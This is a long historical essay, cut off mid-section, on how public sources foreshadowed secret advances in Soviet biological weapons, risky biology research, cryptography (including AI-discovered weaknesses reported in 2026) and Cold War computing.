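The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it. The treaty did not provide for on-site inspections. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971.

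In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Many of its facilities did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export. Smithson estimates that the whole weapons programme employed about 65,000 people, about 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs. Those admitted to the second level of secrecy were told that their work was for defence against American germ weapons, and only those admitted to the third level learned that it was for attack. Many of the people who could have published something revealing therefore did not know what their work was for.

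Foreign readers could find some evidence of the programme. In 1938 the Soviet defence minister said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy did so first (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). (The fullest history of the programme is Leitenberg and Zilinskas 2012.) Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who persuaded the leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons, also promoted biotechnology in public. Scientists at the Soviet anti-plague institutes, some of which helped the weapons programme, published some of their work.

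In a declassified assessment, the CIA inferred from open Soviet biotechnology research and the age of the programme that limited testing of prototype agents might have begun as early as 1981. In 1984 the journalist William Kucewicz argued in the *Wall Street Journal*, from Soviet papers and interviews with émigré scientists, that the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering to make germ weapons. He was right about this, though some of his specific claims remain unproven. The papers themselves showed skill in genetics, which a country also needs to make vaccines and insulin.

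*Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a 1986 booklet from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, publicly accused Moscow of running a biological weapons programme. It also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in South-East Asia, an allegation known as "yellow rain". Independent scientists had already found that samples of the supposed toxin were largely bee droppings. A sceptical reader therefore had good reason to distrust the booklet, even though its main charge was true.

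Soviet officials misread the open record as well. After the United States closed its programme, it let foreign journalists watch it destroy the weapons. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured a former weapons laboratory that was to become a cancer research centre, though the conversion had hardly begun. But the KGB kept telling Soviet scientists, wrongly, that the American work continued. The Americans had encouraged this mistake. Leitenberg describes how, even after 1969, a double agent passed on messages claiming that a secret American programme survived. He concludes from interviews with Soviet insiders that these messages did not cause the Soviet programme to expand.

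### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The authorities blamed infected meat and warned residents in newspapers and leaflets. An American exchange scientist lived in the city from mid-April to mid-May and later told journalists he had not known about the outbreak.

The first accurate report of where and when the outbreak happened appeared in January 1980 in *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine published in Frankfurt. Its anonymous source blamed a cloud of bacteria from a military facility. When the US embassy asked for an explanation in March, the Soviet government said that people had eaten meat from sick animals, and a Soviet medical journal repeated this in May. The US government rejected the explanation but kept most of its evidence secret.

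Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, pressed Soviet officials for details. In 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States with autopsy photographs and a detailed account that traced the outbreak to badly sterilised animal feed. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988), Meselson called this account plausible and said the American version needed objective review. At least one of the best-informed Western experts had therefore found the official Soviet line credible, although The Guardian (2001) later claimed that Western experts had never accepted it.

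Meselson kept asking to visit, and in 1992 he and his colleagues were finally able to investigate on the spot. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe how they did it:

1. They identified victims from a list the government had used to compensate families, from gravestones, and from notes that pathologists had kept. They interviewed relatives to learn where people had been during the day.
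2. They mapped 66 patients. Sixty had worked, lived or attended army reserve classes in a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, with a military microbiology facility at its northern end.
3. They found reports of anthrax among livestock in six villages, all on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
4. They checked wind records from the city's airport. The reservists' classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill two days later. Between those dates, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April. It seldom did so again that month.

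They concluded that bacteria had escaped from the facility into the air that day, and estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

| | *Possev*, 1980 | Soviet physicians, 1988 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Military facility, after an explosion | Infected meat | Military facility, cause of escape unknown |
| Deaths | Roughly 1,000 | 64 | 66 |
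| Who ran the hospital ward | Military doctors | Civilian doctors | Civilians, with little or no military involvement |

The anonymous source was right about the cause but badly wrong about the number of deaths. The physicians gave nearly the right number but a false cause, so accurate details did little to show which account to trust.

Open sources in 1988 contained more evidence about the cause of the outbreak than anyone used. The physicians said that almost a third of the intestinal patients worked at one ceramics factory in the south of the city, and that the sick animals came from villages further south. An American archive held the weather records, which an analyst could have used to check whether the factory and the villages lay downwind of the military site. The result would have raised suspicion but not settled the question, because the physicians explained the factory cases by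 saying it had sold infected meat, and no one abroad knew where the other victims had been.

Checking the speakers' backgrounds would also have helped. One of the visitors, Pyotr Burgasov, was a deputy health minister. According to Zilinskas, he was also a general who had been a deputy head of the Soviet biological defence programme.

Even the 1994 study did not establish what the facility had been doing. Russian officers said they had been working on a vaccine. Zilinskas, relying mainly on accounts from people who had worked in the programme, says the facility's main function was to mass-produce germs for weapons.

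### What the defection added

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He told British and American officials that the supposedly civilian network served the military, and that the programme was about ten times as large as they had thought. Officials were cautious at first because little was known about him in the West, but in March 1990 the two governments asked Moscow to end the programme. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed his account in 1992.

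Before 1989, open sources gave only partial warning of the Soviet programme. By 1980 they gave good reason to suspect the Sverdlovsk facility, and US officials did suspect it, though they also had secret evidence. Open sources did not reveal the size of the programme or the real purpose of Biopreparat. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz told Rorotoko that US intelligence on the programme was better than people commonly think, but much of it was secret too.

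Large gaps remain in what is publicly known about the Soviet programme. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, notes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 921-page history could describe only two Soviet biological weapons and contains almost nothing about how the military planned to use them. Those who have talked about the programme are mostly scientists, and the generals have kept quiet.

### Advances that scientists disclosed themselves

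In January 2001 *New Scientist* reported that Australian researchers had accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, much deadlier while trying to develop a contraceptive to control mouse plagues. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that had been vaccinated. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper the following month. The worry was that someone might alter a human virus in a similar way, although a result in mice does not show that this would work. No such attack is publicly known, so the warning's lead time is already more than 25 years.

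Outsiders had no notice of the experiment itself, because the team announced a finished result. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that earlier papers had made the outcome predictable. They may be right, but they made this argument only after the result was known, and the team had not expected the outcome.

The synthesis of horsepox followed a longer series of public developments. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Officially, only two laboratories still hold smallpox virus. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Poxviruses are far larger, but the polio result was strategic warning that synthesis might eventually bring back smallpox. By 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, with funding from a company that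 wanted a new smallpox vaccine.

Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the work in November 2016, and the company announced it in March 2017. *Science* covered it that July, and the paper appeared in January 2018. The company's announcement came ten months before the paper but after the work was complete, so it gave readers no advance notice of the achievement. A policy on ordering synthetic DNA would have needed to start from the polio result, some 14 years earlier.

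He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, genetically edited human embryos and implanted them, which most of his colleagues considered unsafe and unethical. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. He Jiankui did not list the trial in China's public registry until 8 November, after the birth. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the entry and reported it in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 November. The trial documents mentioned genetic tests on fetuses but did not say whether any baby had been born. He Jiankui confirmed the birth soon afterwards.

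The registry therefore gave no warning of the birth and 17 days' warning of the news. Medical journals generally require researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, but the Chinese registry accepted late entries. If He had registered when he began recruiting couples in 2017, outsiders might have had a year or more to object. Strategic warning was ample, because Chinese scientists had published work on editing non-viable human embryos in April 2015. Several American scientists also knew about He's plans or the pregnancy, but none made this public.

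### Warnings that inform the wrong people

Publishing information about a danger can bring it to the attention of people who want to cause harm. Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American wartime programme, published *Peace or Pestilence* in 1949 as a warning. Some of the Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said that his writings were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. They may have exaggerated his influence, since Soviet leaders had also learned of the Japanese and Western programmes.

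Al-Qaeda is a second example. In a 1999 memo that journalists found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make.

Rosebury's general warning may have given Soviet leaders a reason to want biological weapons, but technical reports could help them build some. Leitenberg says that the Pentagon carelessly published details of its germ bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and that Soviet engineers apparently copied the bomblets. Those details added almost nothing to the public's understanding of the danger.

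The mousepox and horsepox papers are harder to judge because they contained both the warning and the method. Members of the mousepox team said they wanted people to know that this was possible. Evans argued that scientists could now make poxviruses and that the world had to accept this and plan for it. Critics of the horsepox paper replied that a news report would have given the same warning without the methods. The critics have the better argument on this point, although other scientists need the methods to check a result. In 2003 editors of several leading journals said they would sometimes change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits.

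Keeping a discovery secret also prevents vaccine makers, DNA suppliers and regulators from preparing for the danger it poses, while the people most likely to misuse the discovery may already know about it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses almost only left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because these defences often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. It might also have few natural predators, and so spread widely.

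They judged that making one was at least a decade away. If they are right, the warning came unusually early. It also came from the people who would have to do the work. ZME Science reports that one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had stopped her research towards mirror cells. Some of the group wrote in Think Global Health that no one should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks.

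*Wired* said in a 2010 headline that mirror-image cells could transform science or kill us all, which weakens the objection that the 2024 warning gave potential misusers a new idea. Even a capable laboratory can't yet make such cells, but scientists and funders can easily decide not to pursue the work.

Many scientists supported the warning, but governments did less. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California endorsed the call not to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UK's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still saw a need to secure policy commitments. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a meeting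 in Washington that month between congressional staff, scientists and biosafety officers. BBC Science Focus reported that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still a long way off and that people should not confuse it with research on mirror molecules. Such molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would thrive outside a laboratory, since it could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. The scientists who raised the alarm reply that some nutrients have no handedness, so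 a mirror bacterium could eat those. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making the organism.

How much these objections matter depends on what scientists are asked to give up. They would lose almost nothing today by promising not to assemble a living mirror cell, even if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. They would lose more from restrictions on the components, particularly on a mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell build its own proteins. Zhu's objection is strongest for the ribosome, because it would also be a good way to make the drugs. But it would bring a mirror cell much closer, so waiting to act until someone has built the ribosome would use up much of the lead time.

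## Cryptography: how far secret work ran ahead of published work

Cryptography is the study of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Government agencies employ many cryptographers and publish little of their findings. Mathematical discoveries require no uranium, fermenters or rocket ranges, so outsiders have few physical traces to look for. But agencies and companies have since disclosed when they made a few old discoveries, so we can measure how long their secret leads lasted.

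### Public keys in small numbers

For most of history, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to agree on a key. *Public-key encryption* removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps a different key that decrypts it.

In RSA, the best-known system, the receiver chooses two prime numbers, say 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22. She publishes 22 and a second number, 3. To send her the message 4, you raise 4 to the third power to get 64, divide by 22 and send the remainder, 20. She raises 20 to the power of her private number, 7, to get 1,280,000,000. She then divides by 22, and the remainder is 4, your message.

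She found the 7 by calculating (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10 and looking for a number that can be multiplied by 3 and then divided by 10 to leave a remainder of 1. Anyone who can split 22 into 2 and 11 can do the same. Real keys commonly use a number 617 digits long, and no published method can split one in a practical time.

*Cryptanalysis* is the study of how to break cryptographic systems, for example by finding a faster way to factor large numbers. One person could discover such a method with pencil and paper, and an agency could use it for years without anyone noticing.

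### The same discoveries, made twice

In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one in November 1973 that was almost the same as RSA, and two months later Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different method based on powers of numbers. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997.

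Researchers outside the secret agencies meanwhile made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys in November 1976, along with a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line. Three researchers at MIT followed with RSA, which *Scientific American* described in August 1977.

IBM had a longer lead in *differential cryptanalysis*. In this technique, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher. Some patterns appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key. IBM's designers knew the technique by 1974, but outsiders did not learn of it until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented it in August 1990.

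| Result | Held in secret from | Published by others | Secret lead | Earlier work revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997 |
| A method like RSA | November 1973 (Cocks) | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months | December 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key using powers | January 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | December 1997 |
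| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | August 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

The length of Williamson's lead is debatable. His 1974 method required the two sides to exchange three messages, and he did not write up the simpler version, which matches Diffie and Hellman's, until August 1976. Measured from that date, his lead was three months.

An outsider could have inferred almost nothing about the British work. GCHQ had never published on the subject, so its secrecy left no gap in the journals. Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would not confirm it. Open sources missed the discovery, though this was fairly harmless because GCHQ made little use of it.

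We can't use the table to estimate how long a typical lead lasts, because it leaves out leads that are still running or that agencies have never admitted to.

### The unexplained tables in DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The cipher scrambles data by repeatedly looking up values in eight tables. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the values, and the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had been involved in the design. In 1976 Hellman and several colleagues examined the tables and found patterns that were unlikely to have arisen by chance.

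They had found real evidence that the designers were hiding something. Many people suspected a *back door*, a deliberate weakness that lets those who know about it read the messages. But the designers might have been protecting the cipher against an attack they did not want to reveal. Both explanations predicted unusual tables and a refusal to discuss them, so the likelihood ratio between the two was close to 1.

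Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted differential cryptanalysis surprisingly well, and that replacing its tables with random ones made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had built in this protection and kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA. The suspicion of a back door was wrong, but anyone who had inferred that the designers knew of an unpublished attack was right.

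In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published another technique, linear cryptanalysis. DES had no special protection against it, which suggests that the designers did not know of it. Checking a secretly designed system against newer attacks is one of the few ways to estimate what its makers knew, although an agency that knew of an attack might leave the weakness in order to exploit it.

The most serious flaw in DES, its short key, was public all along. A 56-bit key allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in 56 hours.

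### Dual_EC, a suspicion that was right

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC, which came from the NSA. It was much slower than the alternatives, and researchers had already found that its output was slightly uneven.

At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how the standard random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door. The standard contains two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. At each step the generator multiplies both by a secret number *r*, then uses *r*Q to make its output and *r*P to set its next internal state. Someone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q can recover *r*Q from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the part the generator leaves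 out. They can then multiply *r*Q by *d* to get *r*P and predict everything the generator will produce from then on.

Whoever chose P and Q could easily have arranged to know *d*, but no one else could tell whether they had. Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse anyone, but the evidence of a back door was much stronger than it had been for DES, because they had shown exactly how it would work and there was little other reason to use the generator. The designers could also have easily removed the suspicion by generating the points in a way that others could check.

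In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which indicated that the agency had written the standard and put the weakness in it. NIST then told people to stop using the standard. The public warning had come six years and one month earlier. The security writer Bruce Schneier heeded it in 2007 and advised readers to avoid the generator, but RSA Security kept the generator as the default in a popular toolkit until 2013.

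### What Flame gave away

Flame was spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a Microsoft signature, so computers could accept it as a Windows update. They forged the signature by attacking MD5, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. A signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on a harmless file is also valid for a harmful file with the same fingerprint.

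Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst in Amsterdam, examined the forgery and found that its makers had used a form of the attack that no one had published. The forged certificate dated from February 2010, so they had held the method for at least two years and four months.

But Stevens and others had published their own method for producing such collisions in 2007, and had used it in 2008 to forge a certificate for websites. So Flame's makers were ahead in technique, but perhaps not in what they could do with it. Outsiders could not have known about the new variant before someone found the spyware. They did have ample warning that MD5 was unsafe, yet Microsoft was still using it in one part of its licensing system.

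### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography does much the same job as RSA with shorter keys. It relies on curves whose equations contain fixed numbers. For the curves that NIST adopted in 2000, the NSA started from arbitrary numbers called *seeds* and put each one through a scrambling function to get part of the equation. The scrambling makes it impractical to choose a curve first and work backwards to a seed. But the agency could have tried huge numbers of seeds until one gave a curve it alone knew how to break.

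The NSA never explained how it chose the seeds for the NIST curves. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, thinks people were right to be suspicious, given what the agency had done with Dual_EC. The best available account is from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who remembered hashing a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People spent years trying to guess the exact sentence.

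Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, which an internal version of the company's Claude model found in October. The seeds came from a standard random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. According to Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), the employee who posed the problem had not told the model about the joke sentence.

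Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he dates the start of the run that produced P-256, the most familiar curve, to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

The finding leaves much less room for a back door. In 2017 two cryptographers had described a way to exploit the choice of seed, but it needed 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda generously assumed that the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each. That gives about a billion (2³⁰) options, roughly a trillion times fewer than the method needs.

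The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and no one knows why the NSA skipped the others. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), most of the curves' starting points are also unexplained. But specialists were not very worried even before October. Valsorda cites a 2015 argument that if the NSA had known of a weakness in 1997, someone else would probably have found it by then.

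Both the seeds and the generator had been public for 26 years, so anyone could have tried this explanation. People had been looking in the wrong place because they relied on an insider's honest but mistaken recollection.

### The undisclosed findings of 2026

That summer, Anthropic had publicly demonstrated that its models could do cryptanalysis. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data protected by a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, but that checking the AES result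 required an expert.

On 9 September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that mathematics done by AI might break public-key encryption. Twelve weeks later, on 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use.

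In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, did not name the affected systems, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

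Outsiders can still narrow down which systems these are. Moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces public-key systems but leaves ciphers like AES in place, so it would not fix a flaw in AES. The weaknesses are therefore probably in RSA, elliptic curves or something similar. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed replacing. His advice adds little evidence, because the move would replace those systems anyway.

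The companies' actions are better evidence of how serious the findings are than their words. Both have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and disruptive, so a company would be unlikely to do it for show. British officials have also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists, but if they learned of it from the Americans, their confirmation is not independent.

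Two official descriptions of the danger can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports officials saying there was no immediate one. The NSA was also counting the risk from quantum computers, and it noted that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that takes ten years to exploit does not endanger today's card payments, but it could expose a secret that must be kept for thirty years.

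Outsiders cannot tell how close the companies are to breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked it but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. "Enough" might mean a month of computing in a large data centre, or more computing power than anyone will have for years.

The secret lead can't be calculated either, because the companies are withholding the date it began and no one else has published the results. VandeHei traces private talks with the government back to the summer. If the talks covered these weaknesses from the start, the companies had known about them for at least ten weeks when they made their statement.

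Two plausible inferences from public evidence were wrong. Anthropic had published attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, on 30 November, and a reader could easily have taken the NSA's warning two days later as a response. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. Online rumours also claimed that Anthropic had broken RSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it had not broken RSA at the key length in common use.

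### The reported pause

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Reuters then reported that Google had paused too (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Reuters' unnamed sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and the NSA did not respond to Reuters.

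One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If so, no one could have inferred the pause from a lack of publications, which is how Flerov detected secret American fission research. Finished work can keep appearing long after the research behind it has stopped, and Anthropic published the origin of the seeds on 16 October and the lattice papers six weeks later.

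*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing such research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure, including giving defenders time to fix a flaw before others hear of it. But people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and she doubts that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies.

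The history of DES is a partial counterexample, since IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. But few cryptographers worked in the open in 1974, and they did not have AI. Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that held for cryptanalysis, a result Anthropic had in October could be within a Chinese laboratory's reach by the end of January. That would be months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption. The announcement may also help rivals, because they now know there is something to find.

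The case for a pause is stronger if the companies can't keep their findings safe. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, which would include any new attacks the companies discover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide how such research proceeds. However, a pause doesn't fix existing flaws, and it makes defenders less likely to find the next one first. Goldwasser's distinction between delaying publication and delaying research is therefore sound, provided the companies can protect what they find.

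## Computing: two false alarms and two early sightings

A computer is much harder to hide than a method for breaking ciphers, because people can count it, time it or take it apart. Until the machines exist, though, outsiders can only judge a country's computing from its research and plans. Some CIA analysts did this with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and several Western governments with Japan in the 1980s, and both expected far more than those countries achieved. Outsiders did better with two Chinese advances of the early 2020s, which they identified from measured performance and from a chip that anyone could buy.

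### The Soviet cybernetics alarm

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet newspapers at first condemned it as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death, Soviet scientists rehabilitated it and stretched it to cover computers and almost any use of mathematics. They proposed a national network of computer centres to run the planned economy. In October 1961 the Communist Party wrote cybernetics into its new programme, and the press began calling computers "machines of communism".

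*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Slava Gerovitch, Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who headed a CIA task force on the subject, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba cut the briefing short. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers. If America went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel of experts.

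The panel was unimpressed. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American companies already did to organise their own operations. Another, the AI researcher Herbert Simon, recalled telling Wiesner that the CIA's report was "a fairy story". Wiesner toured the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

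In a 1964 report, the CIA's analysts said that architects and engineers were already planning the network's Moscow centre. At the time, the institute responsible for the network worked in a few crowded rooms and had no computer. It got its first in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that the institute had to install in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two computers. The Soviet government spent heavily on computerised management in the 1970s, but as Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others.

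In 1964 the CIA assessed Soviet research on artificial intelligence, mainly from the open literature, and judged it about as advanced as American work. This was defensible for the theory, since Soviet mathematicians had just developed the method of potential functions, which Western machine-learning researchers built on in the 1990s. But the CIA also judged that Soviet engineers would probably be able to produce the equipment once the theories became designs. Good papers on pattern recognition are hardly any evidence that factories can make reliable hardware, such as tape drives.

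Counting computer centres did not help much either. CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) raised the number of centres that "might become nodes" in the network from 240 to 350 in a year. The increase covers centres "built or identified" in 1965, according to a footnote, so some of it may only reflect analysts looking harder. Such centres rarely had more than one machine, and nothing linked them. The report did say, though, that the network was at an early stage, and it attributed Soviet weakness in computers to poor factories. Gerovitch's account leaves this out.

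The agency's economists later did much better when they estimated how many computers the Soviet Union made. CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories had produced about 800 in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States. American experts had examined Soviet machines and found that much of the work was done by hand. Two computers of the same model sometimes differed so much that they could not run the same programs. The report was secret, but part of its evidence came from Western visitors to Soviet factories.

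Open sources could also have corrected the alarm. *What Did the Americans Know* describes a group at RAND that studied Soviet computing using only open material, partly to show the CIA that such material could match espionage. The group's periodical, published from 1967 to 1974, was apparently good enough that Soviet engineers read it to find out what their own colleagues were doing.

The cybernetics scare was a false alarm for Ford's task force and for Schlesinger, though not for the panel. Some sort of programme existed, but without the capability that the task force and Schlesinger feared.

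### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. (The first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense integrated circuits.) The new machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages.

They would do this with logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. For example, if the programmer enters the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine infers that Ann is Carol's grandparent. The planners wanted machines that ran many processors at once and could make between 100 million and 1 billion such inferences a second, at least a thousand times more than existing computers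 could.

Other governments responded quickly. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* lists the Strategic Computing Initiative and an industry consortium called MCC in the United States, the Alvey programme in Britain, and ESPRIT in Europe. These governments had some reason to worry, because an earlier government-backed project had helped Japanese companies catch up in memory chips.

In June 1992 the Japanese government announced at a conference that it would make all the project's results public, according to Hwang (1992), *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, an assessment written in Korea as the project closed. The project had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. They reached the bottom of the target range for speed, but they could not hold a conversation or translate reliably. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a machine specialized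 for logic.

The project had also been fairly small. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts it at ¥54 billion and about 100 young engineers. Its defenders pointed to other benefits. A *New York Times* article of June 1992, which Watkins draws on, credited it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the plan itself, which he called as relevant when he wrote as it had been in 1982. This suggests that much of the plan was still undone.

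Readers confused plans with capability in both cases, though in different ways. Some of the CIA's reports described Soviet proposals as if work on them were well under way. Nearly everyone understood that the Fifth Generation was a plan, but readers wrongly thought it would probably succeed. The plan's ambitious goals were weak evidence, like Sedov's promise of a satellite, because officials seeking money would have written them whether or not they could meet them. The project counts as a false alarm only for people who expected reasoning machines by the early 1990s. The Western programmes had aims of their own, so the false alarm does not show that they were a waste.

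### Supercomputers missing from the ranking

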